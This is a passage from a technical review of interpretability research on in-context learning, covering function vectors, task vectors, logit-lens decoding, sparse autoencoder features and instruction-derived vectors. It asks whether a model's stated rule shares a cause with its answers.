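| Give the antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Translate into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

In the first two rows, the composed vector beat even the demonstrations. This suggests that the model partly separates selecting a word from transforming it, as a stated rule would ("take the last word and name its capital"). The other rows are discouraging, and the antonym vector hardly recombined. At most, some function vectors are structured somewhat like rules.

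### How much ordinary in-context learning depends on these heads

These transfers test whether a vector is sufficient. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models need the heads that supply it by switching those heads off in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each chosen head's output with its average across tasks, which removes information about the current task without giving later layers an unusual input.

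They compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to output that token again. If "hot" appeared again in the antonym prompt, the head would make the token that followed it earlier more likely. Copying is a less obvious explanation for how the model produces "slow" for "fast", because "fast" appears only once.

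At first, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy, though removing function-vector heads reduced it more. The two kinds overlap little, but a head that scores high on one measure tends to score fairly high on the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size.

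Yin and Steinhardt selected the heads with 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others, so the heads also matter for tasks that weren't used to find them. Their result is specific to learning from demonstrations. On another common measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models. Earlier researchers often called that measure in-context learning too, which explains part of the disagreement.

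In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none changed from function-vector heads into induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt measured only the model's answers, so their result doesn't show whether its description of the task would also get worse. One way to test this would be to switch off the same heads and ask the model to describe the task.

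### How the demonstrations add up

A function vector built from averages hides what happens within a single prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, took the summed output of the function-vector heads on one prompt at a time, mostly in Gemma-2-2B, and asked what each demonstration contributed. For each demonstration i, they masked attention so that the last token could see only that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting vector v_i. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum:

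v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

Each weight depends on the demonstration's place in the prompt, and the researchers fitted one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. The weighted sum and the real vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Injecting the sum into a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect.

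The pair "hot: cold" contributes one vector, "tall: short" contributes another, and the heads add them up. But each pair's contribution depends on the other pairs in the prompt. Some pairs are ambiguous: "put: put" fits both "past tense" and "copy the word", whereas "go: went" fits only the first. In one set of prompts, three out of ten pairs were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention to demonstrations in the intact model, but 32%, about an even share, when the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information.

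When the function-vector heads take information from a demonstration, its activations already reflect what came before it in the prompt. This complicates the contrast between reading the rule directly from the vector and deriving it again from the demonstrations. A new derivation would use partly processed activations in which the informative pairs are already marked. The model's description of the rule could therefore share much of its computation with the model's answers without using the vector at the final colon.

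### Where in the prompt the vector forms

A model's description of its task could read the task vector directly only if the vector were somewhere the positions producing the description could use it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for the task vector throughout prompts of the form "Q: true A: false". They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on Qwen3. At each recurring piece of the format ("Q", "A", the colon after each, and the line break between them), they saved the activation and patched it into the same place in a prompt without demonstrations.

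Only activations taken at the colon just before the answer reliably restored accuracy. Activations from the other positions restored almost none on most tasks, however many demonstrations came before them. The few exceptions may be coincidences, because in some tasks the answer can begin with the same token as the query. The vector taken at the colon generally improved as the researchers added demonstrations, up to 32.

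Probes gave very different results. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks a prompt demonstrated, and these were almost perfect at nearly every format token after the first complete demonstration. Accuracy stayed high on a set of list tasks that shared the same words, though vocabulary could still explain part of the classifiers' success, since a prompt full of countries is easy to recognise.

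The researchers describe the decodable signal as inert and the transferable vector as "just-in-time", but the two overlap somewhat. Classifiers trained on the other tokens also recognised the task at the colon before the answer, perfectly for simple tasks and about 75 to 80% of the time for list operations. Moving an activation from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer could also restore some of the task. In general, though, information about the task is present almost everywhere, while a state that can make the model do the task forms mainly where the model is about to do it.

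This affects how to test a stated rule. When asked "What is the rule?", a model writes its description at positions where it isn't about to give an antonym. A probe would probably still find "antonym" there, but that would be weak evidence that the working vector was present. The model could attend to an earlier answer colon where the vector did form, or it could build something similar again from the demonstrations. Li and colleagues did not ask their models for descriptions, so their results don't favor either possibility.

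### Tasks that one vector does not carry

Twelve of the 14 simple tasks transferred well in Gemma 3. The other two were counting tasks, such as answering "two" to "snake, gold, indigo" because two of the words are colors. The models got much better at counting when they saw more demonstrations, but even after 32 demonstrations the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. In Qwen3, counting also failed to transfer, as did English-to-French translation and picking the first of five words. Which tasks a vector can transfer therefore depends partly on the model.

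Tasks with several parts were harder still. In one, the correct response to "upper, Greece, artists" is "lower, Athens, artistes", which combines an antonym, a capital and a French translation. A vector from the colon before the answer carried only the first part of the task. The state for the next part formed later, at the comma before that part's answer. When the researchers patched commas with activations from the matching commas in a demonstrated prompt, the models got the following item right 20 to 46% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the activations came from the colon. For such a task, there may be no single point where one vector holds the complete rule, although a person could state the rule in a sentence.

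Function vectors showed the same patterns in Qwen3, but Li and colleagues could not get them to transfer at all in Gemma 3. They suspect the vectors were too weak relative to Gemma's large activations, so the failure may come from the method rather than from a difference in how the models represent tasks.

The limits are clearest in a comparison that includes longer and more demanding outputs, from *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and MATH500 of harder competition-style ones.

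| Task | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper case | 0 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Translation | 0 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 67.2 | 68.8 |
| Remove duplicates | 0 | 9.4 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| Reverse | 0 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | 58.8 | 73.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 90.8 |
| MATH500 | 19.0 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 61.2 |

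The task operator is Xiong and colleagues' own method, and its success helps explain why single vectors fall short. An attention head's output u is a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions. They split this average into a part from the demonstrations, b, and a part from everything else. If w is the share of attention that goes to everything else, and u′ is what the head would output if the demonstrations were hidden, then

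u = w u′ + b

The equation is exact for any single prompt. The demonstrations add something to the head's output and scale down what the head takes from the query. A function vector reproduces only an addition, and only at one point. Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over several prompts and applied the averages in every layer and at every kind of position.

In the smaller Qwen3-4B, restricting the replay to the fixed words of the template around the query showed which positions mattered. Translation was unaffected, at 67.2%, but reversal dropped from 39.1% to 7.8%. The model evidently uses the demonstrations both while it reads the items to be reversed and while it writes them out, and one vector at the last colon misses most of that.

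These studies did not test the string rules in ArticulateRules. Deciding whether "card" occurs among several words could be more like counting colors than finding an opposite, so one vector might not carry the task. If so, failing to find a connection between such a vector and the stated rule would mean little.

### Putting an answer into words is not stating a rule

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, divide in-context learning into an "inference function", which works out the answer, and a "verbalization function", which chooses the label that expresses it. The second term can be mistaken for the ability to state a rule.

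Tao and colleagues mainly test models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In some prompts, the demonstrations use the labels "true" and "false". In others, they use "cat" for "true" and "dog" for "false". Models can handle such arbitrary labels, and Tao and colleagues suspected that models first reach the same internal answer under either set of labels, then convert it into the label the demonstrations use.

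One experiment tested whether the last token's activation holds an answer not yet tied to a label. It took that activation from a "true"/"false" prompt whose answer was "true" and patched it into a "cat"/"dog" prompt that the model would have answered with "dog". The two prompts contained different test sentences. If the hypothesis is right, the patched model should output "cat", which neither run would have produced by itself.

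The outcome depended on which layer was patched. In Gemma-7B, patching layers 1 to 17 usually left the output as "dog". At layers 18 to 20, the output switched to "cat" at least 70% of the time for nearly every set of labels. From layer 21 onwards, the output was increasingly "true", presumably because the activation already contained the finished label. Tao and colleagues found similar stages in three other models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B, and on sentiment and topic classification.

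The patched activation might have carried only the test sentences, with the second run computing the judgement from them. To check this, the researchers had the first run do a different task, such as identifying the type of text, and patched its activation into a run whose demonstrations called for the original judgement. In all but one setting, the output matched the first run's answer more often than chance, so the activation did carry an answer. The researchers consider this evidence weaker than the main experiment's because the results varied more between tasks.

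This is good evidence that a model can hold an answer internally before it chooses a word for it. But the model is expressing the answer "yes, it follows" as "cat", not stating the rule "answer 'cat' when the second sentence follows from the first". In ArticulateRules, GPT-3 converted its judgements into "True" and "False" very well but could hardly ever describe the rule behind them. A model can therefore have a working verbalization function, in Tao and colleagues' sense, and still have a large articulation gap.

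### What a trigger need not contain

Adding the vector to a prompt with a new query and no demonstrations makes the model answer "slow" far more often, which shows that the vector can trigger the task. Switching off the heads also impairs the model's performance on the task. Together, these results make function vectors a serious candidate for the shared cause that a grounded report would need.

This does not show that the vector contains a rule. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references in programming, where a program can use a short name to run a procedure stored elsewhere, without any description of what the procedure does. If the comparison is apt, the antonym vector may only select a computation in the later layers, and might not encode the fact that this computation finds opposites. The vector has no effect when added in the last layers, which fits this reading.

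Some evidence suggests that the vectors have structure related to their tasks, rather than being arbitrary addresses. Hendel and colleagues found that vectors for related tasks, such as different translations, lie near each other, and Todd and colleagues could take some of their vectors apart and recombine them. The antonym vector decodes to a few words that suggest reversal. A model could in principle turn this content into a description of the task, but it would need a route from the vector to the word "opposite" that is different from the one that leads to an answer such as "slow".

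The attention heads that produce such words may not be the ones that Todd and colleagues' method selects. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose outputs decode to words describing the task, and these heads overlap little with the model's top 20 function-vector heads.

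## What appears when task vectors are decoded into vocabulary

The most direct way to look for a description inside a task vector is to decode it into words with the same step that turns a model's final activations into text. If the antonym vector decoded to "opposite", a word for the rule would be present at the point where the model applies the rule.

### The logit lens

A language model scores its next token by comparing its last activation with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, makes the same comparison earlier. For the activation h_ℓ after layer ℓ,

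scores = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) · W_U + b_U

LayerNorm rescales the activation, as the model does before its final step. The matrix W_U has one column per token, and b_U adds a constant to each token's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, the rescaled activation is (2, 1) and the columns are (1, 0) for "slow", (0.5, 0.5) for "cold" and (−1, 0) for "table". Ignoring the constants, the scores are 2, 1.5 and −2, so "slow" ranks first.

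The logit lens has no trained parts, so unlike a probe, it can't learn to do part of the computation itself. But it assumes that the middle layers already represent information the way the last layer does. At the last layer, it gives the model's actual output scores. At earlier layers, a failure to decode something may mean that the information is missing or that later layers have yet to convert it. The tuned lens tries to correct for this by training a small translation for each layer that estimates the last-layer activation, which is then decoded into vocabulary scores.

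### Mostly answers, occasionally the task

Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors for four tasks in three models. These are the five highest-ranked tokens in two of them:

| Task | GPT-J | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | London, Paris, New, West, Berlin | Paris, its, capital, central, Conc |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | getting, storing, working, moving, playing | cin, thats, gram, Lorenzo, cian |
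| French to English | other, name, the, true, is | Mason, gram, immer, Santi, latin |
| Previous letter | b, c, v, g, s | e, y, unknown, alphabet, preceding |

GPT-J's lists mostly contained possible answers. Pythia 12B's were mostly single letters and common words such as "the", but its "-ing" vector also gave "action", "current" and "simple", which loosely fit a task about verbs in the present simple. LLaMA 13B's lists described the tasks more specifically and included "alphabet" and "preceding". Its translation vector had "English" in ninth place and "translate" in sixteenth, although neither of these two words appeared in the prompt.

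This is weak evidence that a task vector can encode a description of the task. The researchers picked out the relevant words by eye from lists that were mostly word fragments, and they did not report checking how often "translate" appears for other tasks.

Todd and colleagues decoded GPT-J's function vectors and saw a similar mixture. The plural vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", and the past-tense vector gave "received", "changed" and "killed". The English-to-French vector gave broken characters. The antonym vector gave the words closest to a description of its task: "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy". But "lesser" and "wrong" could just be answers to the task, as antonyms of "greater" and "right".

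### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If the decoded words captured what a vector does, another vector that decoded to the same words should have the same effect. Todd and colleagues tested this by optimising a new vector until its decoded probabilities matched those of the original. In one version they matched only the 100 most likely tokens, and in the other all 50,000 or so. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy without demonstrations, in percent.

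| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The antonym row is the most relevant to interpreting a model's stated rule. A vector that decoded to the same top words, including "negate" and "counterpart", produced almost no antonyms. Most of what makes the original vector work therefore lies outside the part that decodes to words about reversal. A model could use that readable part to describe its task correctly while a different part of the same vector determined its answers.

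Matching every token worked better on most tasks, which is not surprising because GPT-J's activations have only 4,096 numbers, so 50,000 scores constrain the vector tightly. The French vector decodes to nonsense, yet a vector rebuilt from the scores of all its tokens translates almost as well as the original, so decoding can preserve information in a form that readers wouldn't recognise.

### A task vector as one demonstration

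Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts as a single demonstration, which the model makes by blending the demonstrations in the prompt. They call this a "representative demonstration" in the 2026 conference version. Their proposal could explain why a task vector decodes to the task's answers.

Their argument starts from a much simplified transformer with linear attention. Each demonstration consists of an input vector x_i and an output vector y_i = Wx_i, where W is an unknown matrix that stands for the task. Earlier theoretical work had shown that one layer of such a model can estimate W by a step of gradient descent, the standard method for fitting a model to data. Leaving out constants, the estimate is

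W′ = y_1 x_1ᵀ + y_2 x_2ᵀ + … + y_n x_nᵀ

and the prediction for a query x is W′x.

Dong and colleagues then inserted a blank token between each input and output, to play the part of the arrow in "hot → cold". They showed mathematically that training can settle on a solution in which attention fills the blank positions with weighted sums of the demonstrations:

x_tv = β_1 x_1 + … + β_n x_n

y_tv = β_1 y_1 + … + β_n y_n

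Small models learned weights that matched this structure. When an experimenter patches the pair (x_tv, y_tv) into a prompt that contains only a query, the pair acts as one demonstration with input x_tv and output y_tv.

In this simplified model, inputs and outputs occupy separate halves of the activation, and the final step uses only the output half. Decoding a task vector therefore gives y_tv, a blend of the demonstrated outputs. If the demonstrations paired France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, the blend would lie close to the vectors for capital cities in general. This explains GPT-J's lists of cities, plurals and past tenses well, but "translate" and "preceding" less well, and it is not obvious why a mixture of "cold", "short" and "slow" would resemble "negate".

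Some evidence from full-sized models supports the proposal. Dong and colleagues traced which earlier tokens mattered most to the answer at each layer. Just before the layer where patching works best, the last arrow token drew broadly on the demonstrated outputs. Altering a later demonstration changed the task vector more than altering an earlier one, as an extension of their theory predicts.

If a task vector is equivalent to one demonstration, it is usually a far more informative one than a randomly picked example. With a task vector and no demonstrations, Llama-13B scored 85% on linguistic tasks and 74% on translation. With one real demonstration and no vector, it scored 56% and 58%. The two were about equal only on factual knowledge, at 69% with the vector and 70% with the demonstration.

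### A rule that one demonstration cannot carry

The proposal makes a testable prediction. With a single demonstration, the estimate of the task reduces to the rank-one matrix W′ = y_tv x_tvᵀ, which maps every query to a multiple of the vector y_tv.

Consider a task that runs in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter ("a → A, B → b"). A matrix W that performs it must satisfy both y = Wx and x = Wy. If W has rank one, x and y are both multiples of the same vector, so x = cy for some number c. Then

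y = Wx = cWy = cx = c²y

and c must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore do a two-way task only if each output equals its input or is exactly its negative.

Dong and colleagues tested two-way tasks on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Task vectors handled each direction separately, as the first two columns of figures show. All figures are in percent.

| Task | Vector, forwards only | Vector, backwards only | Demonstrations, both ways | Vector, both ways |
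|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| English and Italian | 78 | 74 | 70 | 47 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| Copy a letter | | | 100 | 98 |
| Antonym | | | 83 | 73 |

On the letter task, the vector usually led to the right letter but got the case right only about half the time. Copying and antonyms were the exceptions, and Dong and colleagues match them to the two cases the algebra allows, x = y and x = −y. The match is neat, though it relies on the strong assumption that "slow" is the negative of "fast".

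The algebra can't fully explain how a real model behaves. If it did, the model could not even name capitals, because a rank-one matrix would make every answer point in the same direction. Llama can presumably name them because it learned the capitals in training and the vector only has to trigger their recall. The two-way failures also have another possible explanation. The researchers took each vector from a prompt that ended in a query, so the vector may have held only the direction of the task which that query required.

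On either explanation, one vector was not enough for a rule that the model followed perfectly when the prompt included demonstrations. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) likewise conclude in *One Task Vector is not Enough* that models distribute task knowledge over several vectors. Although "switch the case" is a very short rule, a model that stated it correctly would probably not be relying on the vector at the last arrow alone.

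The proposal also makes two of the routes to a stated rule harder to distinguish. If the vector resembles an example more than a rule, a model that read it directly would still have to work out what the example had in common with the task. This is close to deriving the rule afresh from a compressed copy of the demonstrations.

### Vectors that steer without decoding

Nadaf used the logit lens to investigate why steering sometimes fails, expecting that in some cases the lens would decode the right answer from the model's activations even though the vector failed to produce it. The results mostly showed the reverse, with the vector producing the right answer when the lens could not decode it.

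The study covers 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, plurals, object colors, first letters and reversed words. It uses the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". For each template, Nadaf computed the function vector as the average difference in activations between 15 prompts with five demonstrations each and the same prompts without them.

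Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the first token of the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. Twelve tasks and six models give 72 combinations:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The most striking of the ten cases was naming capitals in base Llama. Steering reached 88% when Nadaf added the vector at layer 4, but the lens did not exceed 5.6% at any layer.

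Decoding the vectors themselves was no more successful. Nadaf checked the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and found that, on average, between 0.3 and 3.5% were correct answers to the task, depending on the model. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy, such as those for the past tense, decoded to fragments like "deo", "aber" and "aday". The first-letter vector was a partial exception. In the base Llama, about 82% of its top tokens were single characters, though not the letters the task required.

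Vectors also worked best in early layers, while answers became readable only in late ones. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation, not answers. The decoded vectors are evidence against the idea that function vectors push the model directly towards particular answers, but the comparison in the table is harder to interpret.

### What the comparison measured

The lens readings in the table come from prompts without demonstrations or the vector, while the steering accuracies come from runs with the vector. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's real output, so a low reading there mostly means that the unsteered model was not going to give the answer. That was already known for capitals, which the base Llama named only 8% of the time without help. The ten cases therefore don't show that a vector can work without its result appearing in the lens.

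Nadaf also ran the lens on steered activations, and the results differed between model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's success on object colors from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama, the lens still found capitals in under 8% of cases after steering. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Llama change how later layers process information without writing anything readable into the residual stream.

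Different scoring rules may be a more mundane explanation. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens had to find the answer's first token immediately. A steered reply such as "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but fail the lens test. In the three of the ten cases that involved first letters, the steering test only required the right letter to appear somewhere in three tokens, so many wrong replies could pass by chance.

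The counts depend on how the study scored steering. Nadaf tried many layers and at least eight strengths, and kept the best result for each template. The study defines the steering score as the mean over the eight templates, but its table uses the score of the best template alone. The means, which the study also reports, give 9 cases of steering without decoding and 8 of the reverse. Three of those 8 involve flipping the sentiment of a phrase, where the lens was tested on something easier, telling positive from negative. Even so, most of the asymmetry disappears. The lens also outscored steering on English to Spanish in the base Mistral, by 100% to 92%, although Nadaf states that steering always matches or beats the lens.

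The 10% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral count as undecodable at 9.1%, while first letters in the base Gemma count as decodable at 10.5%.

The main limitation for the question of stated rules is that only answers counted, so a vector that decoded to "capital" or "antonym" would have scored zero. The design also made such words less likely to appear. Every template contains a keyword for its task, both in the prompts with demonstrations and in those without, so subtracting one set's average from the other's removes much of what the keyword contributes. The remainder is what the demonstrations add to a prompt that already names the task. That may be little more than a tendency to answer immediately in a single word, so there is little reason to expect it to decode to words that describe the rule.

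### Stronger decoders

Nadaf made two further attempts to find the missing answers. One was a restricted tuned lens, which gives each number in the activation its own scale and offset:

T_ℓ(h) = (1 + δ_ℓ) ⊙ h + b_ℓ

Here ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. By a slightly different count, this check started from 14 cases where steering worked but decoding did not. The tuned lens resolved only one of them, the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Llama, where success rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

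This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The formula can stretch and shift an activation but can't rotate it, and rotation may be what matters. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) found that later layers rotate early task vectors towards directions that favor the relevant answers. Nadaf also trained the translation to predict the last-layer activations of unsteered prompts. If the model was not about to give the answer on an unsteered prompt, even a perfect prediction would not contain it.

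The other attempt used a small two-layer neural network as a probe. Nadaf trained it on 80% of a task's inputs and tested it on the rest. Nadaf also trained a control probe on the same inputs with their answers shuffled, to show how well a probe can do without any real link between input and answer. The real probe succeeded if it scored above 10% and beat the control by at least five percentage points. These are the ten cases from the original table, in percent.

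| Model | Task | Steering, best template | Steering, mean | Lens | Probe | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Capital | 88 | 67 | 6 | 40 | 13 |
| Llama base | Category of a thing | 40 | 9 | 2 | 44 | 18 |
| Llama base | First letter | 46 | 36 | 0 | 33 | 31 |
| Llama base | Object color | 48 | 36 | 2 | 82 | 88 |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 96 | 78 | 5 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 100 | 75 | 8 | 91 | 35 |
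| Gemma instruct | Object color | 90 | 58 | 6 | 88 | 93 |
| Mistral instruct | Capital | 54 | 27 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Mistral instruct | Object color | 88 | 69 | 7 | 88 | 99 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 44 | 37 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The probe succeeded in five cases. The clearest was first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the probe found 91% of the answers and the lens found 8%. The activations contained the information, but not in a form that the model's final step could turn into the right token.

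Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder, and treats them as the strongest evidence that steering can work where nothing is decodable. Three of them are object colors, where the probe test had little chance of succeeding. There are only about eight colors, so a probe can include them all in its top ten whatever the object is, as the control did. In three other models, the lens found the color in 39 to 73% of cases, but the probe test was still negative.

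The probe had the opposite problem on tasks where nearly every input has its own answer. For plurals in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the lens recovered 90% of the answers and the probe recovered none. A probe trained on about 70 nouns has little chance of predicting a plural that was not in its training data. The same problem probably affects synonyms, which leaves first letters in the base Llama as the only one of the five cases with no obvious flaw in the test.

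### Features instead of words

A vector that makes no sense as vocabulary may still make sense in other terms. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Most of the strengths f_i are zero. Each direction d_i is called a feature. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label "antonym" can fit a feature even if the tokens it decodes to have no clear pattern.

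In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding for In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Gemma 1 2B. They found that a few features could approximate a task vector well. These included task-execution features, which are active where the model is about to perform the task. Adding such a feature to a prompt without demonstrations can make the model perform the task. They also found task-detection features, which are active earlier in the prompt, where the text has just completed an instance of the task. The detection features help activate the execution features through the attention heads and other layers in between.

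A model's description of a task could draw on the features that detect the task or on those that execute it. A feature that detects a completed pair such as "hot: cold" seems at least as plausible a source for the word "opposite" as one that makes the model produce "slow". If the description drew on detection features, it would share a cause with the answers, and that cause would come before the execution state. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied how models perform tasks, not how they describe them, so their results leave both possibilities open.

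### From an unreadable vector to the model's own words

The logit lens decodes a task vector directly, but when a model describes its rule, whatever its attention heads copy from the vector passes through further layers before it becomes a word. Steering shows that later layers can produce "slow" from "fast" and a vector that doesn't reveal the answer when decoded. They might also produce "opposite" from that vector, if they learned how to during training. So a vector that decodes to fragments isn't evidence that the model can't describe the task.

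It does rule out the simplest version of direct reading, in which the vector already contains the task's name as a word and the model only has to copy it. If the name isn't there, the model needs a separate computation to describe the task, and that computation could fail even when the one that produces answers succeeds. An articulation gap would then be unsurprising, even in a model whose descriptions do draw on the task state.

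Even if a task vector decodes to a word that names the task, this does not show that the model uses the vector when it states the rule. "Translate" ranked sixteenth among the tokens decoded from LLaMA 13B's vector when the model was about to output an English word, but the experiment did not connect that ranking to what the model would say if asked for the rule. The same caution applies to attention heads whose outputs decode to task names, and to newer tools such as the J-lens, which is used to find directions that make a model more likely to say a word later.

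## Whether examples and written instructions produce the same task representation

A stated rule looks much like an instruction. "Give the opposite of each word" could be a person's request to a model, or the model's description of what it has been doing. To follow the request, the model has to turn those words into an internal state that makes it answer "slow" to "fast". If antonym demonstrations lead to the same state, the model already connects the state that produces its answers with words for the task.

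If examples and written instructions produce the same task state, it is more plausible that a model describes its task by reading that state directly. This wouldn't establish direct reading, because turning an instruction into a task state is a form of comprehension, and describing a task requires the reverse step. But if examples and instructions produce unrelated states, a model that picked up a task from examples would have no ready-made link between its task state and language. A correct description would then more likely come from working out the rule again from the examples.

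### Function vectors from instructions

Todd and colleagues found function-vector heads by measuring how much each head helped a model recover from shuffled demonstrations. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted this method to written instructions, using about 50 of the same tasks.

Davidson and colleagues needed many instructions for each task, so they showed demonstrations to Llama-3.1-405B and asked it to work out the task and write ten prompts that might help a smaller model. They repeated this 20 times for short instructions and 20 times for longer ones, then kept the five instructions that worked best for each task and smaller model. For antonyms, Llama wrote instructions such as "Reverse the semantic meaning". This step required the model to state a rule from examples, and it didn't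 always state the same one. For a task that involved telling concepts from objects in a list, some of its instructions asked for a verb and others for a word that describes a quality.

An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they also needed another kind of uninformative prompt. They used token strings about as probable as the real instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They then scored the heads as Todd and colleagues did, and built an instruction function vector for each task from the top 20 heads' average outputs on real instructions.

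Adding this vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instructions themselves worked much better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 85% with its five best instructions and 8% on the bare query.

Most of the instruction heads were not demonstration heads. The two sets of 20 shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 in models of this size would share fewer than one head on average. The demonstration heads' effects were also about two to five times as large on average, which suggests that models spread the task over more heads when they follow instructions.

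Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which Davidson and colleagues took as a sign that the vectors carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from making a larger change to the model's activations.

### Mixing heads and activations

A function vector depends on which heads go into it and on the prompts over which their outputs are averaged. Davidson and colleagues separated these two factors by building mixed vectors. One kind used the instruction heads' average outputs on demonstrations, and the other used the demonstration heads' average outputs on instructions. If examples and instructions engaged a single mechanism, the two kinds should work about equally well.

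Both kinds of mixed vector worked less well than the ordinary vectors. In most comparisons, instruction heads with activations from demonstrations did better than demonstration heads with activations from instructions. Vectors built from unrelated heads did no better than no vector, so the mixed vectors carried some information about the task.

The heads' individual scores show a similar asymmetry. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the average increase per head in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points:

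| Heads | Tested on demonstrations | Tested on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Top 20 for instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction-following relies on heads that play a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. In absolute terms, the instruction heads do transfer better, with an effect of 0.37 points on demonstrations compared with 0.19 for the demonstration heads on instructions. But the top heads' effects are generally larger on demonstrations. The instruction heads have 25% of the effect on demonstrations that the demonstration heads have, and the demonstration heads have 28% of the effect on instructions that the instruction heads have. In the three other models with published figures, the demonstration heads transfer better by this relative measure,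 at 33 to 50% compared with 16 to 23%. The scores are therefore weak evidence for an asymmetry, and the main evidence for it is how well the mixed vectors steer.

Training also affects the two formats differently. The developers of OLMo-2 7B published versions of the model from several stages of training, and demonstration vectors worked in all of them, including the base model. Instruction vectors became more effective after fine-tuning on instructions, and again after training on preferences. Instruction vectors from fine-tuned models also worked in several base models, which suggests that the base models could already perform the tasks but were worse at forming the vectors from instructions.

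The two formats may also differ in where the task state forms. When the prompt used demonstrations, Li and colleagues could usually restore the task only with activations from the colon just before the answer. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) took OLMo-2's activations from the punctuation mark that ends a written instruction and patched them into a filler token in front of a bare query. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking, so an instruction evidently produces a usable task state before the model has read the query. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measured success differently.

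Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that patching two layers together could have a larger effect than the two separate patches combined. If attention heads interact in the same way, scoring them one at a time could miss a common mechanism whose parts work only together. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a common representation that their method failed to find.

### How a concept vector differs from a function vector

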